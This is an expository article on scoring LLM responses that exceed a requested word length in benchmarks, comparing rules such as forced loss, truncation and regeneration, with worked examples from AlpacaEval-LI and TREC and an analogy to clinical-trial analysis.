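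Training can greatly improve compliance. *LARFT* (March 2026) rewards a model for writing close to the requested length and also teaches it to count the words in its own output. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's Length Score on LIFEBench from 53.8 to 80.6 and cut its average deviation from 31.0 to 10.8 percent, with little change on general benchmarks. Training on counting alone barely helped. Two models of equal quality can therefore have very different violation rates if only one was trained for length.

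The most recent figures for frontier models come from *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), which gave models packets of ten to twelve military planning documents and asked for a brief of at most 3,000 words. Its software cut off anything beyond that limit before grading.

| Model | Briefs that reached the cap | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27 of 30 | 90% |
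| Claude Fable 5.1 | 39 of 50 | 78% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 17 of 30 | 57% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 30 | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 50 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 of 30 | 0% |

Capability does not explain this split. Claude Sonnet 5 always stayed below the cap, while the stronger Claude Opus 5 almost never did. Luna and Sol, which Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues describe as two configurations of one model, had almost the same quality score. The task asks for a lot of material in limited space, and GPT-6 Astra scored higher without the cap, so these rates probably overstate how often models would exceed a 200-word cap on an everyday question. They still rule out the assumption that current models comply by default.

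### The wording of the instruction

Most benchmarks state every length with the same template. In 2026, Zhan and colleagues tested whether the template matters by asking for the same exact word counts in different ways. The table shows the share of compliant responses, averaged across nine models and separately for three of them.

| Instruction | Nine models | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
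| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Answer using exactly N words." | 54.9% | 80.7% | 59.3% | 58.3% |
| "Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words" | 48.2% | 64.3% | 63.0% | 55.0% |
| "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N" | 36.7% | 35.7% | 60.0% | 56.7% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N." | 33.8% | 83.0% | 44.7% | 42.0% |

The first three wordings are all natural, though few evaluators would choose the last. Opus 4.8 leads Sonnet 4.6 by 21 points with the first wording but trails it by 24 with the third. Two evaluators who each used only one wording could therefore confidently reach opposite conclusions about which model follows length instructions better.

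The wording "Your answer should have no length other than N words" lowered compliance by 12.2 points across eleven models compared with the plainest wording. Ambiguity doesn't seem to be the cause, because five people all understood it as a request for exactly N words. The most disruptive wording, "Use no word count except N", reversed the order of 24.1 percent of the pairs of models.

The effect was smaller when the models were allowed a range of lengths. For 8 to 12 words, the average for six models was 89.4 percent with a positive instruction, 85.8 percent with a prohibition and 80.6 percent with "avoid". Zhan and colleagues did not test caps, and their responses were only about a sentence long, so the effect on a 200-word cap is unknown. Still, a violation rate from a single template partly measures how well that template suits each model.

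Zhan and colleagues recommend measuring compliance over several wordings and reporting the average, the worst result, and the gap between the best and worst. For a quality comparison, three or four natural wordings tried on a small set of prompts are probably enough. If the violation rates are similar across wordings, the evaluator can use one template. If they differ a lot, the evaluator can widen the tolerance or rotate the wordings across prompts, so that the result doesn't depend on a single phrase. Both models, and the model that writes the references, should get the same wording on any given prompt.

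### When violations outweigh quality

A simple calculation shows how many violations a comparison can tolerate. Suppose that a violation counts as a loss, and that a model's compliant responses win about half of their comparisons. Each percentage point of violations then costs about half a point of win rate. If two models' compliant-only win rates differ by d points, violations affect the result as much as quality does when

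$$|V_A - V_B| \approx 2d$$

If two models are five points apart in quality, a difference of more than ten points in their violation rates affects the comparison more than quality does. Since one of the models may have no violations, 10 percent is a reasonable upper limit for any single model's violation rate. The limit should be lower when the models are closer in quality. With 800 prompts, a win rate near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, and a violation rate of 7 percent is enough to shift the win rate by that much. GPT-4 Turbo's violation rate of 46.1 percent would lower its win rate by about 23 points.

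A trial with 100 prompts per model will reveal a serious problem but cannot settle a borderline case, because 8 violations out of 100 are consistent with a true rate from 4 to 15 percent. If a model exceeds the limit, the evaluator can check how far over the requested length the violations are. If most are over by a few words, the cause is probably the counter or the tolerance. If responses run far over, the requested length may be too tight for the task, and the evaluator can raise it for all models and repeat the trial.

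## Scoring responses that miss the requested length

Even with a reasonable cap and a consistent word count, some responses will miss the requested length. The evaluator needs a rule for scoring them, and that rule partly determines what the win rate measures.

Suppose a prompt asks for at most 300 words, the reference response has 290, and the tested model writes 330. An LLM judge that reads all 330 words gives the tested response a 60 percent chance of being better than the reference. With a 10 percent tolerance, the response would just pass and score 0.60. Without a tolerance, the evaluator could handle it in several ways.

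### Forced loss

Under forced loss, a response that misses the requested length scores 0 without being shown to the judge. Yuan and colleagues use this rule in AlpacaEval-LI and MT-Bench-LI, where they treat the limit as a hard constraint that the reference response always satisfies.

The length-instructed win rate then measures how often a model's response is both short enough and better than the reference. This matters when the text has to fit a form that rejects anything over 300 words. A model can't raise its win rate by padding past the limit, but it can still pad a 200-word answer to 295 words.

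Forced loss gives developers a strong reason to teach their models to count words, and it rewards aiming below the limit. By the earlier estimate, violations on 10 percent of prompts lower a model's win rate by about 5 points. Aiming 20 words lower is worthwhile if it eliminates those violations and the missing content lowers the win rate by less than that.

The rule's main weakness is that it ignores how far a response misses the limit. If the limit is 300 words, a 301-word response scores the same as a 900-word one, and both lose to the reference even if the reference is poor. A one-word disagreement between two word counters can therefore turn a win into a loss. A low win rate also doesn't show whether the model writes poorly or just misses the limit.

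### Dropping the comparison

The evaluator can instead leave the prompt out of the average. If C is the set of prompts on which both responses were compliant, the compliant-only win rate is

$$W_C = \frac{100}{|C|}\sum_{i \in C} s_i$$

This measures how good a model's responses are when it keeps to the requested length.

If responses that miss the requested length are excluded from scoring, a model isn't penalized for missing it, and its score may rise. If the model tends to run long on difficult questions, its average leaves out those questions and keeps the easier ones. This can happen without any developer intending it. The next section calculates how much this selection can change a ranking.

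Dropping responses also shrinks the prompt set quickly when an evaluator compares many models, because scoring them all on the same prompts requires removing every prompt on which any model missed the length. If ten models each meet the requested length on 90 percent of prompts, and their misses are unrelated, about 35 percent of the prompts remain.

### Regenerating until the response complies

A third option is to keep asking the model for responses until one meets the requested length, and to judge that one. The score then measures the model together with the software that checks the length and asks again. Many applications work this way, so the rule can be realistic.

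If each attempt at a prompt misses with probability v, independently of the others, the model needs 1/(1 − v) attempts on average to meet the requested length, and the chance that k attempts all miss is v^k. At a violation rate of 46 percent, the average is about 1.9 attempts. At 90 percent, the average is ten, and there is a 35 percent chance that the first ten attempts all miss. The evaluator therefore has to set a maximum number of attempts and decide in advance what happens when the model reaches it.

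Repeating the same prompt helps only if the output varies. The evaluator can instead tell the model that it wrote 330 words and ask for a shorter version, but a model that complied the first time never got that chance to revise. A fair comparison should at least report how many attempts each model needed, because otherwise a model that complies at once gets no credit for it.

Regenerating over-long responses also favours a model's shorter answers. If its thorough answers usually exceed the cap and its superficial ones don't, the evaluator will mostly judge superficial answers.

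Developers can have the system itself enforce the length limit, so that the evaluator never sees a violation. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (Zendel, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes seven systems that research a topic and write a cited report of up to 1,024 words, a limit enforced by their software. The systems' average lengths over 119 topics still ranged from 389 to 937 words, so enforcing a cap did not make the reports equally long. This matters because LLM judges' preferences correlated with length in the team's own tests. The most expensive system cost $2.82 per report, so to remove a few words, it would make more sense to repeat only the final draft than all of the research.

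Regeneration is especially suitable when later text depends on earlier text. In an AI debate experiment, two models argue for opposite answers over several turns, and a judge decides which answer is right. A word limit on each argument stops one side from winning by writing more. If exceeding the limit meant a forced loss, the side that kept to it would win even if its answer was wrong. Dropping the comparison would discard the whole debate because of one long turn. If the model rewrites the long argument before its opponent sees it, the debate can continue normally.

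### Cutting the response at the limit

The evaluator can also keep the first 300 words of the response and discard the remaining 30. The score then measures the quality of those 300 words. A model doesn't need to count accurately under this rule, but it needs to put the important material first.

*Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*, by Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, describes an evaluation in which systems wrote cited reports from news articles in four languages. TREC is the Text Retrieval Conference, run by the US standards institute NIST. Each request came once with a limit of 2,000 characters and once with a limit of 10,000. Most of the 61 submitted sets of reports exceeded the limit, and the organisers cut them to length before scoring. The table shows the average lengths for four of the teams before the cut.

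| Team | Average length with a 2,000-character limit | Average length with a 10,000-character limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GenAIus | 1,735 | 6,311 |
| IDACCS | 2,344 | 11,663 |
| ncsu-las | 2,947 | 5,789 |
| DFKI | 10,761 | 10,715 |

DFKI's reports were about equally long under both limits, so truncation removed roughly four fifths of the text from those written for the shorter limit. The ncsu-las reports lost about a third of their text, but one of that team's systems still had a nugget coverage of 0.232 in the human assessment, among the highest. Nugget coverage is the share of expected facts that a report states and supports with a citation. A fact in the first 2,000 characters counts fully, no matter how much text the organisers cut after it.

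Truncation is less suitable for pairwise comparison. A judge may mark down a story without its ending, or an argument that stops mid-sentence, for being incomplete. But truncation can also help the model that exceeded the limit. If the limit is 300 words, a 900-word response cut to that length would still benefit from a verbosity bias when compared with a compliant response of 240 words. Telling the judge about the cut introduces another influence on the verdict.

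Evaluations that count facts need to enforce a length limit, because more space lets a system include more facts. When Lawrie and colleagues scored the reports automatically, one GenAIus system covered 47.8 percent of the expected facts within 2,000 characters and 64.4 percent within 10,000. Organisers of the Document Understanding Conferences (DUC), a series of summarisation evaluations in the 2000s, also cut summaries that ran over the limit. More recently, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did the same with the 3,000-word briefs in MA-Bench.

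The rule is less clear in TREC's main track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which systems search a document collection and write an answer from what they find. TREC RAG (2024) and TREC RAG (2025) both set a maximum of 400 words. In the 2025 guidelines, the organisers say they will cut lists of search results after 100 entries, but they give no consequence for an answer over the word limit. Elsewhere they describe the limit as "less than 400 words", which would exclude an answer of exactly 400. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, explain that the main score for an answer's content is the share of essential facts it fully supports. Additional words can raise this score but never lower it, so entrants needed to know how answers over the limit would be treated.

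The software for checking entries does not establish how responses over the length limit are treated. TREC RAG's *TREC 2024 RAG* (2024) tells entrants to look for dropped sentences in the checking program's logs, but does not say whether sentences could be dropped because of length. HLTCOE's *RAG Run Validator* (2025), a program for several TREC tracks, can check responses against a character or word limit, but treats exceeding the limit as an error only if the user turns on a strict setting.

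Organisers who cut responses also have to specify the unit of length. An entrant, wufanyou, raised this in *Regarding to maxiumn number tokens of response for llama 3* with the organisers of a competition that limited responses by tokens. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and Llama 2 has one of 32,000, so cutting a response to the same number of tokens can leave more text with Llama 3's tokenizer than with Llama 2's.

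### A penalty that grows with the excess

Users often don't mind a few extra words but do mind a response twice the requested length. A penalty that grows with the excess reflects this. LongBench-Write, for example, averages its length score with a quality score, both out of 100. For a request of 300 words, a 330-word response gets 96.7 for length, so the extra 30 words raise the average if they add more than 3.3 points to the quality score.

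This kind of rule lets a model trade length for quality, and the evaluator has to set the price. In a pairwise comparison, one way to do so is to adjust the judge's probability p that response A is better:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \lambda\,(e_A - e_B), \qquad e = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\ell - L}{L}\right)$$

Here e is a response's relative excess over the cap, and λ sets how severe the penalty is. In the invented case, the tested response has e = 0.1 and the reference has e = 0. With λ = 1, the tested response's score falls from 0.60 to 0.58. With λ = 5, it falls to 0.48, which turns a narrow win into a narrow loss.

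The data alone don't determine the right value of λ. An evaluator could ask users how much better a response must be for them to accept 10 percent more text, but without such evidence the value is a guess. A light penalty may also fail to remove the length bias that led the evaluator to state a length. If the judge overvalues longer responses by more than the penalty subtracts, padding still raises a response's score.

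### Changing the number in the prompt

Under forced loss and the growing penalty, a model's score depends partly on how well it counts words. If a model consistently writes 10 percent too much, the evaluator can ask it for fewer words instead of penalizing it, then compare the resulting responses.

An early version of Lech Mazur's *LLM Creative Story-Writing Benchmark* had 34 models write 500 stories each. Every story had to be 400 to 500 words and include ten assigned elements, such as a character, an object and a setting. Six LLMs then graded each story on 16 questions about its plot, characters, originality and use of the required elements.

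Mazur first asked every model for a story of 400 to 500 words, but the stories varied too much in length. Mazur then told the models to keep track of the word count after every sentence. This made the lengths somewhat more consistent, but not enough for fair grading, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's stories were still much too short. Finally, Mazur adjusted the requested word count for each model until its stories came out at roughly the intended length. The final grades come from these stories.

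Mazur justifies the adjustment by arguing that the benchmark should test how well models write, not how well they count or follow formatting instructions. A user who got a story of the wrong length might also ask for a different number. Mazur adds that the adjustment did not require judging the stories' content, so it gave no opportunity to pick the better ones.

An evaluator can estimate the new number from a trial. If a model asked for L words writes $\bar{\ell}$ words on average, the next prompt should ask for about

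$$L' = L \times \frac{L}{\bar{\ell}}$$

For a model that averages 330 words when asked for 300, the formula gives a new request of 273 words. It assumes that the output shrinks in proportion to the request, which may not be true, so the evaluator has to run another trial and perhaps adjust the number again. Under a cap, the average should be somewhat below the limit, or about half of the responses will still exceed it.

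This method gives developers no reason to improve a model's counting. It also can't help a model whose lengths vary widely, because changing the requested length moves the average but doesn't necessarily reduce the spread. The models also no longer answer the same prompt. A model asked for 600 words may plan a story with more scenes than one asked for 450, even if both stories end up at 450 words. The evaluator may also spend much more effort on some models than on others. Mazur reports that Qwen QwQ and the Llama 3 models needed the most work on their prompts before length and format were right.

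Meeting a length precisely may make a response worse. Mazur observed that o1 and o3-mini seemed to force too many of their stories into the exact range, and suggested that this could have hurt their grades. If so, a benchmark that required exact compliance would favour these models, while one that ignored compliance would give them no credit for meeting the length.

According to Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing*, the version with absolute grades ended in August 2025, and later versions compare stories in pairs. Mazur also moved to a strict range of 600 to 800 words. A strict range makes counting words part of the task again, but it prevents large differences in length, which matter more when a judge sees two stories side by side.

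### Reporting quality and compliance separately

An evaluator doesn't have to combine quality and compliance into one number. Yuan and colleagues publish the violation rate next to the win rate. On AlpacaEval-LI, GPT-4o had a violation rate of 39.0 percent and a win rate of 35.7 percent, while Llama 3 70B had rates of 10.2 and 38.5 percent. The violation rates suggest that GPT-4o lost many comparisons because of length, so its lower win rate may not mean that it writes worse.

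These two figures overlap, though, because the win rate already counts every violation as a loss. To separate them more cleanly, the evaluator can report the compliant-only win rate with the violation rate. The 330-word response would then count as one violation and not affect that win rate. A reader who needs strict compliance can give the violation rate more weight, and someone who plans to edit the text can mostly ignore it.

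The compliant-only win rate still has the selection problem caused by dropping comparisons, but readers can use the violation rate to judge how serious it might be. In practice, two scores don't always produce a ranking. If one model writes better and the other complies more often, the evaluator has to choose between them or leave the choice to the reader. Developers may also advertise only the score on which they do well.

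### Direct comparisons between two tested models

Forced loss is simple in AlpacaEval-LI because the reference response always meets the length requirement. But an evaluator may want to compare two tested models directly, as Arena does. Then either or both responses can miss the requested length, which gives four cases to score.

| Rule | Both comply | Only A misses | Only B misses | Both miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
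| Forced loss | Judge decides | B wins | A wins | Undefined |
| Dropping | Judge decides | No result | No result | No result |
| Regeneration | Judge decides | A tries again | B tries again | Both try again |
| Truncation | Judge decides | Cut A, then judge | Cut B, then judge | Cut both, then judge |
| Growing penalty | Judge decides | A's chance falls | B's chance falls | The larger excess costs more |
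| Prompt adjustment | Judge decides | Change A's number and rerun | Change B's number and rerun | Change both and rerun |
| Two scores | Judge decides | Record A's violation | Record B's violation | Record both violations |

Both models may often miss the requested length on the same prompt. For example, if the two GPT-4 Turbo versions missed independently of each other on AlpacaEval-LI, both would miss on about 23 percent of the prompts. The real figure is probably higher, because a tight cap makes both models more likely to exceed it.

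One way to complete the forced-loss rule is to give both models a loss when both responses miss the limit. This is consistent with treating the limit as a hard constraint, but the two models' win rates would no longer add up to 100%. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for turning pairwise results into a ranking, also has no outcome in which both sides lose.

Sending both responses to the judge avoids this problem but brings back verbosity bias, because no length limit applies. If its opponent is likely to miss the requested length, a model has no incentive to stay within it and could write 900 words. Awarding the win to the response that exceeds the limit by fewer words discourages this, but a three-word difference can then decide the comparison.

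When both responses miss the requested length, a tie is usually the best choice. Each model gets half a point, the win rates still add up to 100%, and neither model gains from writing even more. But a tie also gives both models credit for unusable responses, so the evaluator should report how many ties arose this way. To avoid this problem entirely, the evaluator can compare every model with a reference response that meets the requested length.

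### The 330-word response under each rule

The table applies the rules to the invented response, which the judge would have scored at 0.60 in full.

| Rule | What the judge reads | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forced loss | Nothing | 0 |
| Dropping | Nothing | None, and the average covers one prompt fewer |
| Regeneration | A new response of at most 300 words | The judge's score for the new response |
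| Truncation | The first 300 words | The judge's score for those words |
| Growing penalty | All 330 words | 0.58 with λ = 1, or 0.48 with λ = 5 |
| Prompt adjustment | A new response to a request for about 273 words | The judge's score for the new response |
| Two scores | Nothing | No quality score, and one violation |

Truncating a response might hardly change its score if the last 30 words only repeated the main point, but the response would probably lose if those words contained the recommendation the user had asked for.

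### Which rule suits which purpose

An evaluator choosing a model for a product with a hard limit should treat text that is too long the way the product does. If the product rejects it, the evaluator should count it as a loss, using the product's own counter and no additional tolerance. If the product cuts the text, the evaluator should cut it at the same point. If the product retries, the evaluator should allow the same number of attempts, count a response that is still too long after the last one as a loss, and record the extra time and cost. A model that usually needs two attempts may still be the better choice if it is cheap and writes well.

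The compliant-only win rate measures writing quality most directly, as long as violations are rare and the evaluator reports the violation rate next to it. If a model violates the limit on more than about 10 percent of prompts, adjusting the length requested from that model is better than dropping so many comparisons. The evaluator should choose the new number on a separate set of prompts and keep it fixed during the real test, to avoid the temptation to keep adjusting it until a favoured model does well. The evaluator can then leave out comparisons in which a response still violates the limit.

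Forced loss can work well for training if the data also show that quality matters within the limit. Yuan and colleagues trained models this way with length-instruction fine-tuning (LIFT). LIFT starts from pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other, and makes two versions of the prompt with different length limits. Suppose the preferred response has 330 words and the other has 240. Under a limit of 340 words, both comply and the preferred response still wins. Under a limit between the two lengths, such as 300, the preferred response is too long and loses. If the preferred response is the shorter one, it wins under both limits. The two responses never both miss the limit.

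The table compares AlpacaEval-LI results for three ways of training the same Llama 2 70B base model. All three use DPO, and R-DPO adds a length penalty that doesn't depend on any limit in the prompt.

| Training method | Violation rate (%) | Win rate (%) | Mean length (words) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 65.8 | 4.6 | 216 |
| R-DPO | 45.0 | 7.7 | 178 |
| LIFT with DPO | 7.1 | 13.6 | 151 |

The general penalty made responses shorter, but the model still exceeded the limit on almost half of the prompts. LIFT reduced violations much further because its examples connect response length to the number in the prompt. Much of the rise in win rate comes from avoiding automatic losses for exceeding the limit, so it doesn't show that the model writes three times as well. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, which already had a low violation rate, replacing ordinary DPO with LIFT raised the win rate only from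 25.1 to 25.6 percent.

Forced loss is less useful when training rewards each response separately instead of learning from pairs. If all of a model's attempts exceed the cap, an attempt of 310 words scores 0, the same as one of 900. A growing penalty would penalize the 900-word attempt more. A developer could therefore begin with a growing penalty and switch to forced loss once most attempts comply.

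## Working out how the scoring rule changes the ranking

Dividing a model's length-instructed win rate by its share of compliant responses removes the forced losses for noncompliance, and the resulting ranking may be quite different.

### Win rate as compliance times quality

Suppose a benchmark has N prompts and the tested model complies on the set C. Every other response scores 0, so only the compliant ones contribute to the length-instructed win rate W:

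$$W = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i = \frac{|C|}{N}\times\frac{100}{|C|}\sum_{i\in C}s_i = (1-v)\times c$$

Here v is the violation rate as a fraction and c is the compliant-only win rate. A model that complies on 80 percent of prompts and wins half of the comparisons that reach the judge has W = 0.8 × 50 = 40. The identity also holds when there are ties, since s_i can be any number from 0 to 1. Rearranging it gives c = W / (1 − v).

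In AlpacaEval-LI, compliance affects W only through v. Yuan and colleagues show the judge the original instruction without the length limit, so the judge cannot credit a response for keeping to the limit.

### The AlpacaEval-LI ranking

The table applies the division to the figures that Yuan and colleagues published for seven instruction-tuned models.

| Model | Violation rate (%) | Length-instructed win rate (%) | Rank | Compliant-only win rate (%) | Rank |
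| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.2 | 38.5 | 1 | 42.9 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 39.0 | 35.7 | 2 | 58.5 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 37.0 | 32.9 | 3 | 52.2 | 4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 46.1 | 29.9 | 4 | 55.5 | 3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 49.3 | 29.2 | 5 | 57.6 | 2 |
| Mistral Large | 17.6 | 28.8 | 6 | 35.0 | 6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.0 | 22.5 | 7 | 24.2 | 7 |

Llama 3 70B leads under forced loss but is only fifth on compliant responses. Of the 21 pairs of models, seven change order.

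Sampling error cannot explain a change of this size. Llama 3 70B leads GPT-4o by 2.8 points under forced loss, which is less than the margin of error of about 4.7 points for that difference. On compliant responses GPT-4o leads by 15.6 points, with a margin of about 5.7. (Both margins treat each verdict as a plain win or loss, and the two models' results as independent.)

Llama 3 70B's lead under forced loss is also fragile. If GPT-4o's violation rate were 34.2 percent instead of 39.0 and its compliant-only win rate stayed the same, the two models would tie. A slightly wider tolerance or a different word counter might change which model comes first.

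The results on MT-Bench-LI are similar. Llama 3 70B exceeds the limit on 20.3 percent of prompts, about twice as often as on AlpacaEval-LI. It has the third-highest win rate, 28.5 percent, but again ranks fifth on compliant-only win rate, with 35.8 percent. Claude 3 Opus ranks first on both measures, with 33.1 and 53.3 percent.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so neither ranking is a guide to current models. The identity still applies to current models, and their compliance differed even more on the MA-Bench briefs.

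### Training gains that come from compliance

The same calculation shrinks the apparent advantage of length-instruction fine-tuning (LIFT). On the Llama 2 70B base model, LIFT appeared to triple the length-instructed win rate of ordinary DPO, from 4.6 to 13.6 percent. But the compliant-only win rates are 13.5 percent for DPO, 14.0 percent for R-DPO (DPO with a general length penalty) and 14.6 percent for LIFT.

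If DPO's violation rate had fallen from 65.8 percent to LIFT's 7.1 percent and its compliant responses had stayed as good, its length-instructed win rate would have risen to 12.5 percent, which accounts for 7.9 of the 9.0 points gained. The remaining difference in c is well within the margin of error, partly because DPO complied on only about 274 prompts.

Yuan and colleagues also trained three other models with DPO and with LIFT. Each cell below gives the DPO figure first.

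| Starting model | Violation rate (%) | Length-instructed win rate (%) | Compliant-only win rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 70B Base | 65.8 → 7.1 | 4.6 → 13.6 | 13.5 → 14.6 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 15.1 → 2.7 | 10.4 → 14.2 | 12.2 → 14.6 |
| Llama 3 8B Base | 58.1 → 6.1 | 5.0 → 11.1 | 11.9 → 11.8 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 7.1 → 3.1 | 25.1 → 25.6 | 27.0 → 26.4 |

For both base models, nearly all of the gain comes from better compliance. For the Llama 2 chat model, better compliance accounts for only about 1.5 of the 3.8 points gained, but its gain in c is also within the margin of error. Yuan and colleagues designed LIFT to improve compliance, so these results don't make it a failure.

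### Different models comply on different prompts

Each model's c covers a different set of prompts, so c is not the true quality score. GPT-4o's c covers about 489 of the 802 prompts in AlpacaEval-LI, and Llama 3 70B's covers about 720.

These sets are not random samples. Yuan and colleagues observe that the April 2024 GPT-4 Turbo exceeded limits above 200 words especially often, and that Claude 3 Opus showed a similar trend. The prompts on which these two models complied therefore tend to ask for shorter answers. The mix of opponents may also differ, because three models of unequal strength wrote the reference responses.

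This can reverse a ranking. Suppose a benchmark has 100 prompts that need short answers and 100 that need long ones. Among responses that comply with the length limit, model A wins 70 percent on the short prompts and 40 percent on the long ones, while model B wins 65 and 35 percent. A is five points better on both kinds, but B exceeds the limit on most of the long prompts.

| Model | Short prompts: wins / compliant responses | Long prompts: wins / compliant responses | Compliant-only win rate (%) | Length-instructed win rate (%) |
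| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 70 / 100 | 40 / 100 | 55 | 55 |
| B | 65 / 100 | 7 / 20 | 60 | 36 |

B scores higher when only compliant responses count because this excludes its responses to 80 prompts that are hard for either model to win. Forced loss ranks the models correctly here but exaggerates the gap between them.

The better model can lose on both measures even when the violation rates are equal. Suppose A, the better model, instead complies on only 20 of the short prompts and all of the long ones, so that both models have a violation rate of 40 percent. A's compliant-only win rate then falls to 45 percent and its length-instructed win rate to 27 percent.

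Some evidence suggests that the order by c is roughly right for the real models. Yuan and colleagues also list length-controlled win rates on ordinary AlpacaEval, where the prompts state no length. The seven models rank in the same order there as they do by compliant-only score, with win rates of 57.5, 55.0, 50.0, 40.5, 34.4, 32.7 and 22.9 percent from GPT-4o down to Llama 3 8B. These win rates cover every prompt, so selection by compliance cannot have produced them. However, the two measures share most of their instructions and both use GPT-4 as the judge, so any bias in that judge could affect both.

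### What the missing comparisons could change

Forced loss hides how the judge would have scored a model on the prompts where it missed the requested length. Let m be the win rate the model would have had on those prompts if its responses had complied. Its win rate over all prompts would then be

$$Q = (1-v)\,c + v\,m = W + v\,m$$

Since m lies between 0 and 100, Q lies between W and W plus the violation rate in percent. These worst-case bounds hold regardless of why the model missed the length or how good the missing responses would have been.

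| Model | Lowest possible Q (%) | Highest possible Q (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B | 38.5 | 48.7 |
| GPT-4o | 35.7 | 74.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 32.9 | 69.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 29.9 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 29.2 | 78.5 |
| Mistral Large | 28.8 | 46.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 22.5 | 29.5 |

The bounds determine the order of only four of the 21 pairs, all involving Llama 3 8B. It is worse than Llama 3 70B, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and, by less than half a point, the November 2023 GPT-4 Turbo. The intervals of GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B overlap, so the published figures alone don't show which would be better if both always complied. Accounting for sampling error would widen every interval a little.

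An evaluator can still ask how badly GPT-4o would have to do on its missing prompts to fall behind. Suppose Llama 3 70B would do as well on its own missing prompts as on the rest, which gives it Q = 42.9. GPT-4o overtakes it if

$$35.7 + 0.39\,m > 42.9$$

which holds when m is above about 18 percent. Even if Llama 3 70B won every comparison it forfeited, GPT-4o would need to win only a third of its own. It won 58.5 percent of the comparisons that reached the judge, so a rate below 18 percent on the others seems unlikely. GPT-4o was probably the better writer of the two at these lengths, despite its lower score under forced loss.

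When the bounds overlap, they don't settle the ranking. This calculation is more informative in that case because it gives a specific number that readers can judge plausible or not.

### The same problem in clinical trials

Medical researchers often face a similar problem because patients stop taking the drug under test. *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* (Dodd, White and Williamson, 2017) cites a review in which 98 of 100 trials reported some deviation from the assigned treatment.

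Researchers traditionally choose between an intention-to-treat analysis and a per-protocol analysis. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for planning trials, defines an intention-to-treat analysis as one that includes the outcomes of all participants in the groups to which they were randomly assigned. A per-protocol analysis includes only the participants who completed the study without major deviations. Forced loss resembles an intention-to-treat analysis because it keeps every prompt, and the compliant-only win rate resembles a per-protocol analysis.

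The two can give very different results. Dodd and colleagues describe a trial of vitamin A in 450 Indonesian villages, where a fifth of the children assigned to the vitamin never received it because the distribution system failed. Infant mortality fell by about 40 percent in the intention-to-treat analysis, which measures the effect of the distribution programme. The effect of the vitamin itself was larger, a reduction of over 70 percent among children who would have received it if assigned to it, estimated by a more careful method than a per-protocol analysis. Similarly, W measures a model's writing together with its ability to keep to a length, while c is an attempt to measure the writing alone.

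Trial statisticians distrust per-protocol analysis for the same reason that c is unreliable. Dodd and colleagues explain that different treatments are hard to keep up for different reasons, so the patients who persist with one drug are unlikely to resemble those who persist with another. In the Coronary Drug Project, a trial of heart drugs, patients who took their placebo regularly survived better than patients who did not, so taking the pills must have been correlated with something else that affected survival. Compliance with a word limit can likewise be correlated with how easy the prompt is.

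### Five ways to treat a missed length

Intention-to-treat matches forced loss only loosely, because it uses a patient's actual outcome. Its closest equivalent would be to let the judge read the response that ran over. The *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019) has more exact terms. It comes from ICH, an international council that writes guidelines for drug regulators and companies. An estimand is a precise description of the effect a trial is meant to estimate, and ICH asks researchers to define it before they design the trial.

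The guideline sets out five strategies for handling events, such as stopping a drug, that affect what an outcome means. Each strategy corresponds to one of the scoring rules for length.

| ICH strategy | If a patient stops taking the drug | If a response misses the requested length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treatment policy | Use the patient's final result anyway | Judge the whole response |
| Composite variable | Count stopping as a failure | Forced loss |
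| Hypothetical | Estimate the result had the patient continued | Regenerate the response or adjust the number in the prompt |
| While on treatment | Use the results up to that point | Cut the response at the limit |
| Principal stratum | Study only patients who would continue on either treatment | Compare only on prompts where both models comply |

The table doesn't include the ordinary compliant-only win rate. ICH warns that a per-protocol analysis may not correspond to any relevant estimand, because it may not compare similar patients. The difference between two models' values of c has the same problem. Each value describes one model on its own set of prompts, so the difference doesn't describe any single set.

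ICH also allows different strategies for different events. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) notes that slow connections, rate limits and safety refusals often leave empty responses in benchmark data. A rate limit has nothing to do with the model's writing, so the evaluator can run the prompt again. A refusal or a 900-word response is the model's own behaviour, so it needs a scoring rule.

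The evaluator therefore has to record why a response is missing. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), a benchmark of how consistently LLM judges decide, records judges' refusals separately from output that its software could not read.

### Comparing only the survivors

The principal stratum strategy comes from *Principal Stratification in Causal Inference* (Frangakis and Rubin, 2002), which groups patients by what would happen to them under each treatment, including the one they did not receive. *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification* (Rubin, 2006) gives an invented example in which a drug affects both survival and quality of life.

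| Share of patients | With the drug | Without the drug |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | Live, quality of life 900 | Live, quality of life 700 |
| 40% | Live, quality of life 600 | Die |
| 20% | Die | Live, quality of life 800 |
| 20% | Die | Die |

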